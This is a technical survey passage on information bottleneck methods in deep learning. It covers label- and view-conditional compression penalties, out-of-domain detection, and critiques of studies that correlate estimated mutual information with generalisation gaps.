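Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) prove a more general version in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*. Whenever one representation holds less information about the input than another, the more informative one helps to predict some label that the less informative one does not, so no compression is safe for every future task.

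The exact unconditional objective leads to the same loss, since it has the same best encoder for any β below 1. The relation between classes can survive, however. Zha and colleagues found that the learned priors for T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts were close together, with sandals near trainers and trousers far from the other clothes. This arrangement describes only the classes, so it doesn't distinguish one shirt from another.

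### Inputs from another domain

A classifier trained only on slides of colon tissue has no reason to learn what makes a picture a tissue slide, because every training image is one. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turn this into a theorem. They split the input into class features x_y and domain features x_d, and assume that the two are independent. Then

I(X;Z) = I(x_y;Z) + I(x_d;Z|x_y)

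The second term raises the penalty and adds no label information, so it is zero for a sufficient representation with the lowest I(X;Z). By independence, I(x_d;Z) can't exceed that term, so it is zero as well. The theorem is about the unconditional penalty, but it also holds for I(X;Z|Y), because the two penalties differ only by I(Y;Z), which is constant across sufficient representations.

The theorem describes Z only on the training distribution, where the domain is constant, so no encoder could make Z carry information about the domain. Detecting a handwritten digit among tissue slides depends on where the encoder maps an image unlike any it was trained on, and the theorem doesn't determine that.

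Yang, Kar and colleagues ran experiments on 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, playing cards, plant diseases and yoga poses. They held out a third of the classes in each, trained on the rest, and measured how often a detector accepted unfamiliar images at the threshold where it accepted 95% of familiar ones. The unfamiliar images were either the held-out classes or pictures from other domains, such as digits, street numbers and chest X-rays. The table shows averages over ten of the datasets, excluding a rock dataset with many outliers, and lower values are better. All rows start from DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on varied images.

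| Representation and detector | Held-out classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, distance to nearest training images | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned on one domain, same detector | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned, classifier's confidence | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| Pretrained filter first, then fine-tuned network | 65.2% | 3.2% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the argument because they use the same architecture and detector. Training on one domain made the network better at detecting new classes within it and much worse at detecting images from outside it. The filter in the last row recovers most of the lost performance by rejecting any image that is further from the training images, in the pretrained representation, than 99% of those images are.

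These networks were trained with ordinary supervised losses and no information penalty, so the results show a drawback of supervised training in general, not of VIB or CEB. Yang, Kar and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure I(x_d;Z). A detector's success sets a lower limit on that information, but a detector may also fail because it uses the information badly. The colon results suggest that this happened. For a fine-tuned ResNet50, a detector based on the classifier's confidence accepted 53.0% of foreign images on average (the abstract attaches this figure to MNIST digits, for which it was 38.2%). A nearest-neighbour detector on the same network accepted 13.2%, so the network had kept much of the domain information.

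Compression has helped detection in other work. Fischer's CEB networks at ρ = 0 were better than a deterministic network at telling digits from clothing. In *What Information Matters?*, Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026) study graphs, where each node has features and links to other nodes. They prove that an information bottleneck makes a network more confident on familiar nodes and widens the gap in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar ones. Their full method cut false acceptances by up to 34%, but it also trains separate networks to isolate cues that come only from the features or only from the links, so the improvement can't be attributed to compression alone.

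The two sets of findings are compatible. Compression packs each class into a tight cluster. An image from outside the training distribution is then easier to detect if it is mapped between clusters, but indistinguishable from a class member if it is mapped inside one. Neither penalty controls which happens, because both are averages over the training data.

### Conditioning on a second view

Conditioning on something richer than the label keeps more. Federici and colleagues take two views of the same thing, such as two distorted copies of a photograph, and penalise I(V₁;Z|V₂), the information that Z holds about the first view once the second is known. The identity from the label case applies unchanged:

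I(V₁;Z) = I(V₁;Z|V₂) + I(V₂;Z)

Conditioning the penalty on a second view, instead of on the species, makes it remove what the views do not share. Suppose the second view of a toy photograph shows the same breed with a new background and new lighting. A copy of the whole photograph then has an excess of 3 bits, compared with 6 under the species condition. The breed encoder has an excess of zero, compared with 3, so the penalty no longer pushes it to discard the breed.

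If neither view contains information about the later label that the other lacks, a Z that keeps everything the views share loses no label information. If the views share only the class, the penalty reduces to the label-conditional one, and if they are identical, it is zero for every encoder. Training uses the encoding of the second view in place of the class-conditional prior.

Federici and colleagues tested this on MNIST images distorted by small shifts, rotations and corrupted pixels. They trained the encoders without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to Z with either ten labelled images or all 60,000. The comparison includes autoencoders, which reconstruct the image from Z under an unconditional penalty.

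| Training | I(X;Z), nats | I(Y;Z), nats | Accuracy, 10 labels | Accuracy, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two views, conditional penalty, λ = 1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| Two views, no penalty | 11.1 | 2.3 | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| Autoencoder, penalty weight 4 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 55.9% | 96.0% |
| Autoencoder, penalty weight 8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 43.8% | 87.2% |

The representations in the first and last rows contain similar amounts of information about the image, but the autoencoder's contains half as much about the digit. Without a label or a second view, there is no signal for which information the penalty should spare. Compression helps most with ten labels, where a classifier is unlikely to learn which parts of Z to ignore.

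Ten digits need about 2.3 nats, so Z in the first row has kept little except the digit, even though handwriting style should survive a small rotation. A likely reason is that corrupted pixels make style only partly predictable from the other view, and a weight of 1 removes features that the views share imperfectly, just as it blurred the true bit in the example with flipped labels. It would probably not be possible to identify the writer from this Z.

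The same problem arose when the two views were photographs and their user tags. One picture has the topics "clouds", "sky" and "structures", but its tags mention only colours, a town centre and a building. The sky appears in the photograph but not in the tags, so the penalty counts it as excess. Strong compression helped a great deal when few labelled pictures were available, but slightly reduced accuracy when all the labelled pictures were available. Federici and colleagues attribute the reduction to such mismatches.

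*Compressive Visual Representations* (Lee, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) adds the CEB penalty to SimCLR and BYOL, two methods that learn from pairs of distorted copies of an image without labels. The researchers report higher accuracy and better robustness to a range of domain shifts. With a ResNet50, a linear classifier on the compressed BYOL features reached 76.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.5% for a network trained on the labels. At double width, the figures were 78.8% and 77.8% respectively.

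Lee and colleagues also offer a reason for the robustness. For SimCLR, the penalty is nearly the divergence between the encodings of the two distorted copies of an image, so reducing it makes the encoder change less between nearby images. But this divergence gives only a lower limit on how sharply the encoder can change, and they say that lowering it does not prove the encoder smooth everywhere. The encoder is smoother around the distortions used in training, which may not include the ones an attacker would find.

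### When within-class information is worth keeping

Within-class information is a nuisance when Z will only be used to predict the label and new inputs come from the same source as the training data. Removing it helps most when some of it is linked to the label by accident, like the grass behind the dogs, and labelled examples are scarce. Within-class information is needed when later tasks use finer labels, when the system has to recognise inputs unlike its training data, or when the labels are noisy, as in the example with flipped labels.

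The same feature can make a classifier less robust and help identify the type of input. A grey border around an X-ray has no diagnostic value, and a classifier that relies on it may fail at another hospital, but the border is good evidence that the image is an X-ray.

For that reason it can be better to compress one representation and keep another. The domain filter does this with two networks, while Lee and colleagues use one. They apply the penalty to the final layers and use an earlier, deterministic layer for later tasks. By the data processing inequality, that layer contains at least as much information about the image as the compressed Z computed from it.

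## Measured compression and the generalisation gap across trained networks

The experiments described so far varied the penalty and recorded accuracy. Other studies train many networks, measure how compressed each one is, and check whether the more compressed ones have smaller generalisation gaps. Kawaguchi and colleagues ran several such studies to test their bound, which adds I(X;Z|Y) to the encoder-data information I(φ;S). The sum usually tracked the gap better than compression alone, but using I(X;Z) instead of I(X;Z|Y) as the compression term made little difference.

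They report two main kinds of correlation. A Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, and a Spearman correlation is 1 when the two quantities rank the networks in the same order.

### Small networks with I(X;Z) held near a constant

In the first study, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 small networks to sort points on a plane into five classes, using 50 training points. The last hidden layer produced a noisy Z, and an adjustable penalty kept the estimated I(X;Z) at 1.5, about half the value reached without it. The networks differed in width, weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights), training sample and random seed. They discarded 36 networks that classified fewer than 85% of the training points correctly. The table shows how each measure correlates with the gap in loss when they estimated I(X;Z) and I(X;Z\|Y) from 500 fresh points.

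| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z) | 0.371 | 0.165 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) | 0.384 | 0.229 |
| I(φ;S) | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| I(X;Z) + rescaled I(φ;S) | 0.393 | 0.268 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) + rescaled I(φ;S) | 0.413 | 0.302 |

These correlations are weak. The best measure accounts for 17% of the variation in the gap, compared with 14% for I(X;Z). A correlation of 0.4 across 180 networks has a standard error of about 0.06, and the networks share only three training samples among them, so differences of 0.01 to 0.03 between rows could be due to chance.

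The design also held I(X;Z) nearly constant, which removed most of the variation that could have correlated with the gap, so a low score in the first row was expected. The more informative result is that networks with about the same I(X;Z) still had test accuracies from 79% to nearly 100%.

The encoder-data term improves the correlation with the generalisation gap only after rescaling. Its raw estimates are so large that adding I(X;Z|Y) to them leaves the correlation at 0.021. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore multiplied the estimates by a constant that gave both terms the same average. The theorem adds the two terms in the same units, without a rescaling constant, so the rescaled sum tests the looser claim that both terms matter.

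The correlations also depend on which points are used for measurement. With a second estimator, based on random sampling, the Pearson correlations were 0.29 for I(X;Z) and 0.32 for I(X;Z|Y) on the 500 fresh points, but −0.10 and 0.04 on the 50 training points. Memorisation may explain the difference, since the lookup-table encoder of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues looks perfectly compressed on the data it memorised.

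### 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10

The second study used ordinary deterministic networks with no constraint on information. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three depths, three weight decays, three batch sizes, five training sets of 15,000 images and four random seeds. They measured each network at the input, the output of the first convolutional layer, and the outputs of three groups of residual layers.

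Their bound holds for every layer at once, so the natural summary of a network is the smallest value over its layers. They also tried the average. The table gives correlations with the generalisation gap in loss.

| Measure | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), average over layers | 0.848 | 0.212 |
| I(X;Z\|Y), average over layers | 0.848 | 0.214 |
| I(X;Z), minimum over layers | 0.715 | 0.720 |
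| I(X;Z\|Y), minimum over layers | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| I(φ;S) for the whole network | 0.537 | 0.292 |
| I(X;Z) + I(φ;S), minimum over layers | 0.864 | 0.849 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) + I(φ;S), minimum over layers | 0.863 | 0.851 |

Conditioning on the label has almost no effect on how well measured compression correlates with the generalisation gap. The conditional and unconditional measures have Spearman correlations that agree to four decimal places when averaged over layers, and the conditional measure does slightly worse when the minimum over layers is used. Adding the encoder-data term I(φ;S) to the conditional minimum raises its Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.86 and its Pearson correlation from 0.71 to 0.85. These data support adding the encoder-data term more than conditioning on the label, although the layer averages already reach a Spearman correlation of 0.848 without that term.

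### Why the two measures nearly tie

If the information terms are exact and the representation determines the label of every image, the identity implies that I(X;Z) and I(X;Z|Y) differ by H(Y), which is 3.3 bits for ten balanced classes. Subtracting the same 3.3 bits from every network's I(X;Z) changes neither the ranking of the networks nor how well a straight line fits, so both measures have the same correlation with the generalisation gap, however many networks one trains.

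Training accuracy ranged from 54% to 100% across the CIFAR-10 networks, with an average of 93%, so some networks did not fully fit their labels. Even so, the label information can differ between networks by at most 3.3 bits, which is little if I(X;Z|Y) varies by much more.

However, the estimates in the table don't satisfy the identity. For the network with the lowest test loss, the estimates at the deepest measured layer are 5,703 for I(X;Z) and 5,330 for I(X;Z|Y). They differ by 373, over a hundred times what the label information could explain. An exact calculation on 15,000 images would give at most log₂ 15,000, or 13.9 bits, for either term.

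The cause is the estimator. To get a numerically stable upper bound, Kawaguchi and colleagues averaged the divergence between the noisy representations of every pair of images. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate, these averages reduce to

estimate of I(X;Z) = (total variance of the noise-free Z) / σ²

estimate of I(X;Z|Y) = (variance of the noise-free Z within classes) / σ²

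where each variance is summed over the coordinates. In the one-dimensional dog-and-cat example, with centres at ±2, the formulas give 17 and 1 nats, while the exact values are 1.03 and 0.347.

The two estimates differ by the variance between class centres, divided by σ². In the CIFAR-10 network above, this difference is 6.5% of the total at the deepest measured layer and 2.8% at the input. The measures nearly tie because almost all the variance lies within classes, so their near tie is weak evidence about label information. In a layer where each class has collapsed into a tight cluster, the two estimates could rank networks very differently.

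Conditioning did make a difference in a smaller study by Kawaguchi and colleagues, who trained 144 networks with a noisy Z on 8,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The table gives Spearman correlations with the generalisation gap in loss.

| Estimator and dataset | I(X;Z) | I(X;Z\|Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, MNIST | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Sampling, Fashion-MNIST | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| Pairwise, MNIST | 0.79 | 0.79 |
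| Pairwise, Fashion-MNIST | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The sampling estimator satisfies the identity, up to sampling noise, and can't exceed the logarithm of the number of images. If most networks come close to that cap, their estimates of I(X;Z|Y) barely vary, and small differences in label information could reorder them. Kawaguchi and colleagues don't discuss this pattern. It is the best evidence for conditioning in their experiments, but the cruder pairwise estimator predicted the gap better on both datasets, and with that estimator conditioning made no difference.

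### How the choice of noise changes the answer

The CIFAR-10 networks are deterministic, so Kawaguchi and colleagues had to add noise to Z purely for the measurement. Their method, kernel density estimation, treats each image's representation as a small Gaussian cloud, or kernel. They chose the size of the cloud in two ways. The results above use the size that makes the observed representations most probable, subject to the estimated information not rising with depth. The other, called adaptive, scales the noise with the largest activation in the layer.

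The input layer provides a check on both rules. There Z is the image itself, so I(X;Z) is the same for every network, apart from differences between the five training sets, and a good measurement of it should not correlate with the generalisation gap. The Spearman correlation between the measured I(X;Z) and the gap is −0.02 under the adaptive rule and 0.68 under the maximum-likelihood rule.

That correlation can only have come from the noise. The rule that information must not rise with depth ties the noise at the input to the estimates for later layers, so the input's score reflects what the rest of the network does. The input also affects the layer averages because it has the largest estimate, which makes up 56% of the total over the five layers in the best network.

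Switching to the adaptive rule lowers the Spearman correlation of the averaged I(X;Z) from 0.85 to 0.74 and raises that of the minimum from 0.71 to 0.80. The adaptive rule also weakens the case for the encoder-data term, because the minimum of I(X;Z) alone then has a Pearson correlation of 0.852, higher than that of any combined measure. The combined measures still have a higher Spearman correlation, at 0.82 compared with 0.80.

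The estimates of I(φ;S) are even further from real information. Kawaguchi and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the weights that gradient descent visits on each training set, then measured how far apart these Gaussians were. With five training sets, an exact calculation could give at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The reported values for the best network run from 3,714 after the first convolutional layer to 5.8 million at the deepest measured layer. The sum of I(X;Z|Y) and I(φ;S) is smallest at the first convolutional layer, where I(X;Z|Y) contributes 17,790 of 21,504. For this network, the measure with the best correlation is therefore mostly the spread of the representation within classes after one layer.

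Binning rounds each neuron's output instead of adding noise. Kawaguchi and colleagues used ten bins per neuron on additional networks trained on the five-class problem. Among the networks trained without an information penalty, I(X;Z) alone predicted the gap best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.22 for I(X;Z|Y). Adding the rescaled encoder-data term to I(X;Z) lowered the correlation to 0.24.

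### Does compression happen by itself?

An older dispute also concerns the measurement problem. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small fully connected networks train in two phases. In the first, I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) both rise as the network fits its labels. In the second, which is much longer, I(X;Z) falls. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and suggested that the compression explains why deep networks generalise.

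In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed each of these points. They found a compression phase with tanh activations, which flatten out at both ends, but not with linear activations or ReLU. Networks could generalise without the phase and fail to generalise with it. The phase also appeared under gradient descent on the whole training set at once, which has no randomness.

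Binning explains much of the difference in measured compression between activation functions. Suppose a neuron outputs tanh(wx), with x uniform between −1 and 1, and its output is sorted into bins of width 0.5. At w = 1, the four bins are almost equally full and the estimated information is 2.0 bits. At w = 10, about 95% of outputs fall in the two outer bins and the estimate drops to 1.3 bits, although the output still determines x exactly. For a ReLU neuron, increasing the weight by the same amount spreads the outputs over more bins, and the estimate rises from 0.8 to 3.0 bits. Weights often grow during training, so the estimate can fall or rise without any change in how much can be inferred about x from the output.

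Results from later studies depend on the estimator in a similar way. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) describes work by Gabrié and colleagues that found compression with ReLU on tasks whose inputs contain both relevant and irrelevant information. It also describes a kernel-based analysis of VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, that found both phases. The estimates in that analysis violated the data processing inequality at one layer, which exact values can't do. Instead of estimating information, Spiridonov and colleagues measure how well a decoder can reconstruct each layer's input from its output.

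Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided infinite information by using hidden neurons that output only 0 or 1. I(X;Z) is then finite and equals H(Z), which can be estimated by counting activation patterns. The estimate is reliable only for narrow layers, up to about ten neurons with 10,000 images. In much wider layers, nearly every image gets its own pattern, so the estimate approaches log₂ 10,000 whatever the network has learned.

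In a large majority of 375 networks trained on four datasets, I(X;Z) ended at least 25% below its peak, so compression does occur during training in these networks. In one network trained on MNIST, I(X;Z) ended only slightly above log₂ 10, which suggests that Z had settled into roughly one pattern per digit.

However, more compressed networks were not reliably more accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger computed 19 rank correlations between I(X;Z) and accuracy, one for each combination of dataset, architecture and layer, mostly across different strengths of weight decay. The correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. Twelve were positive, meaning that more compressed networks tended to be less accurate, and seven were negative. On MNIST alone, the correlation was −0.76 for one architecture and 0.78 for another.

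Nothnagel and Geiger offer underfitting as one explanation, since a representation also becomes compressed when it loses information about the label. Conditioning could matter here, because losing label information lowers I(X;Z) but leaves I(X;Z|Y) unchanged, whereas dropping nuisance information lowers both. They also estimated I(Y;Z), and subtracting it from I(X;Z) would give I(X;Z|Y), but their correlations use only I(X;Z).

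Saxe and colleagues found that when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, their networks did compress that part while fitting the labels, even though total information about the input could keep rising. Similarly, in the toy photographs, an encoder that switches from recording the lighting to recording the species keeps I(X;Z) at 1 bit while I(X;Z|Y) falls from 1 bit to 0, so a plot of I(X;Z) during training would not show this compression.

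Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replaced the compression term with one based on synergy, the information that input features provide only in combination. For example, two random bits together determine whether they are equal, but neither bit alone gives any information about this. Their complexity term averages the information that each feature alone, and all the other features together, provide about the network's correct predictions. With this term, they found a compression phase for all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, whereas I(X;Z) showed one only for tanh.

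This doesn't settle the dispute over I(X;Z), because the new term doesn't involve the hidden representation. Westphal and colleagues also note that with perfect training accuracy, the variable it describes becomes the label itself. The term then depends only on the data, so it has the same value for every network that fits the labels and cannot predict which will generalise. They estimate it by binning as well. In a separate test on residual networks of eight depths, the generalisation gap tended to be smaller when predictions depended more on combinations of image content and augmentation noise (Pearson −0.79). Only depth was varied, so anything else that changes with depth could explain the correlation.

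### Prequential regret on the same grid

Yang and colleagues applied their prequential regret, the extra code length needed to encode the training labels block by block, to the same grid of 540 CIFAR-10 settings. Its correlation with the gap in loss was 0.878 (Spearman) and 0.921 (Pearson), higher than that of any measure in the 2023 study. The lead was larger for the gap in error rate, where the regret had a Spearman correlation of 0.885 and the best earlier measure had 0.758.

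The later paper copies its earlier numbers from the 2023 paper but omits that paper's best row from its table. The regret's Spearman correlation with the loss gap is 0.030 higher than that of the best measure in the table, and 0.015 higher than that of the omitted one. The later paper also attributes the copied numbers to adaptive noise, but they come from the maximum-likelihood rule.

The two sets of correlations also come from different networks. Yang and colleagues trained their own networks, in up to 40 stages with a higher initial learning rate, and counted only those with training accuracy above 85%. They say the 2023 paper used the same filter, but that paper reports such a filter only for the five-class problem, and its CIFAR-10 statistics include networks with training accuracy as low as 54%. A difference of 0.015 between the correlations therefore means very little.

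A high correlation is unsurprising, because the regret is largely a sum of losses on unseen data, and the gap is the loss on unseen data minus the training loss. For the last block, a network trained on 13,200 of the 15,000 images predicts the labels of the remaining 1,800 or so. The comparison omits an obvious baseline, the loss on a held-out tenth of the training set.

Yang and colleagues again report Pearson correlations of at least 0.9 on CIFAR-100, across 99 networks, 57 of which differ from one another only in the dropout rate and the repeat. The information estimates of Kawaguchi and colleagues didn't finish within 48 hours on this dataset, so there was no other measure to compare with the regret.

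### What a correlation can show about a penalty

Training error alone predicts the gap about as well as the best information measure in the 2023 study. Its correlation with the loss gap is −0.81 (Spearman) and −0.85 (Pearson). The correlation is negative because networks that fit their training data poorly have little room for a gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues also observed that their networks fall into clusters, determined mostly by batch size and weight decay. A measure can therefore correlate strongly with the gap by separating well-fitted networks from underfitted ones, even if compression has no effect of its own.

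In the same collection, networks with larger loss gaps tended to have lower test error (Spearman −0.46), though higher test loss (0.70). Choosing the network with the lowest value of a measure that tracks the gap could therefore yield one that classifies new images less accurately.

Training against a measure can also remove most or all of its correlation with the gap. When Kawaguchi and colleagues added an information bottleneck penalty in the binning experiment, the correlation fell from 0.30 to −0.04 for I(X;Z) and from 0.22 to 0.04 for I(X;Z|Y). Adding encoder-data information raised neither correlation above 0.09. The penalty can lower the measured value in ways unrelated to overfitting, and it may leave the networks with similar values.

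One of those ways is to add noise. In the dog-and-cat example, I(X;Z|Y) falls from 0.347 to 0.112 nats whether the variance of the encoder's outputs within each class is cut to a quarter or the variance of the added noise is quadrupled, but only the first change tightens the classes. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, examined the relationship between information and class tightness in about 500 networks, some of them trained with CEB, whose penalty is also an estimate of I(X;Z|Y). Low information did not reliably go with tight classes, and the direction of the relationship could reverse with the training settings. They suspect that generalisation is the hidden factor that influences both.

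Other measures of generalisation have the same weakness. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that small changes in training that barely affect a network's performance can reverse the trend of many such measures. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) reports that a measure's usefulness on corrupted CIFAR-10 images depends strongly on the kind of test data. A ranking of measures from one grid of settings may not hold on another.

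Testing more networks that all fit their labels would not help in choosing between I(X;Z) and I(X;Z|Y), because the exact measures rank such networks identically and any difference in their correlation with the generalisation gap comes from the estimators. An informative study would need networks whose label information varies, and would change only the penalty and its weight while holding the other hyperparameters fixed. Narrow binary layers would make it possible to measure I(X;Z), I(Y;Z) and I(X;Z|Y) reliably in such a study, but Nothnagel and Geiger varied only the architecture and the weight decay.
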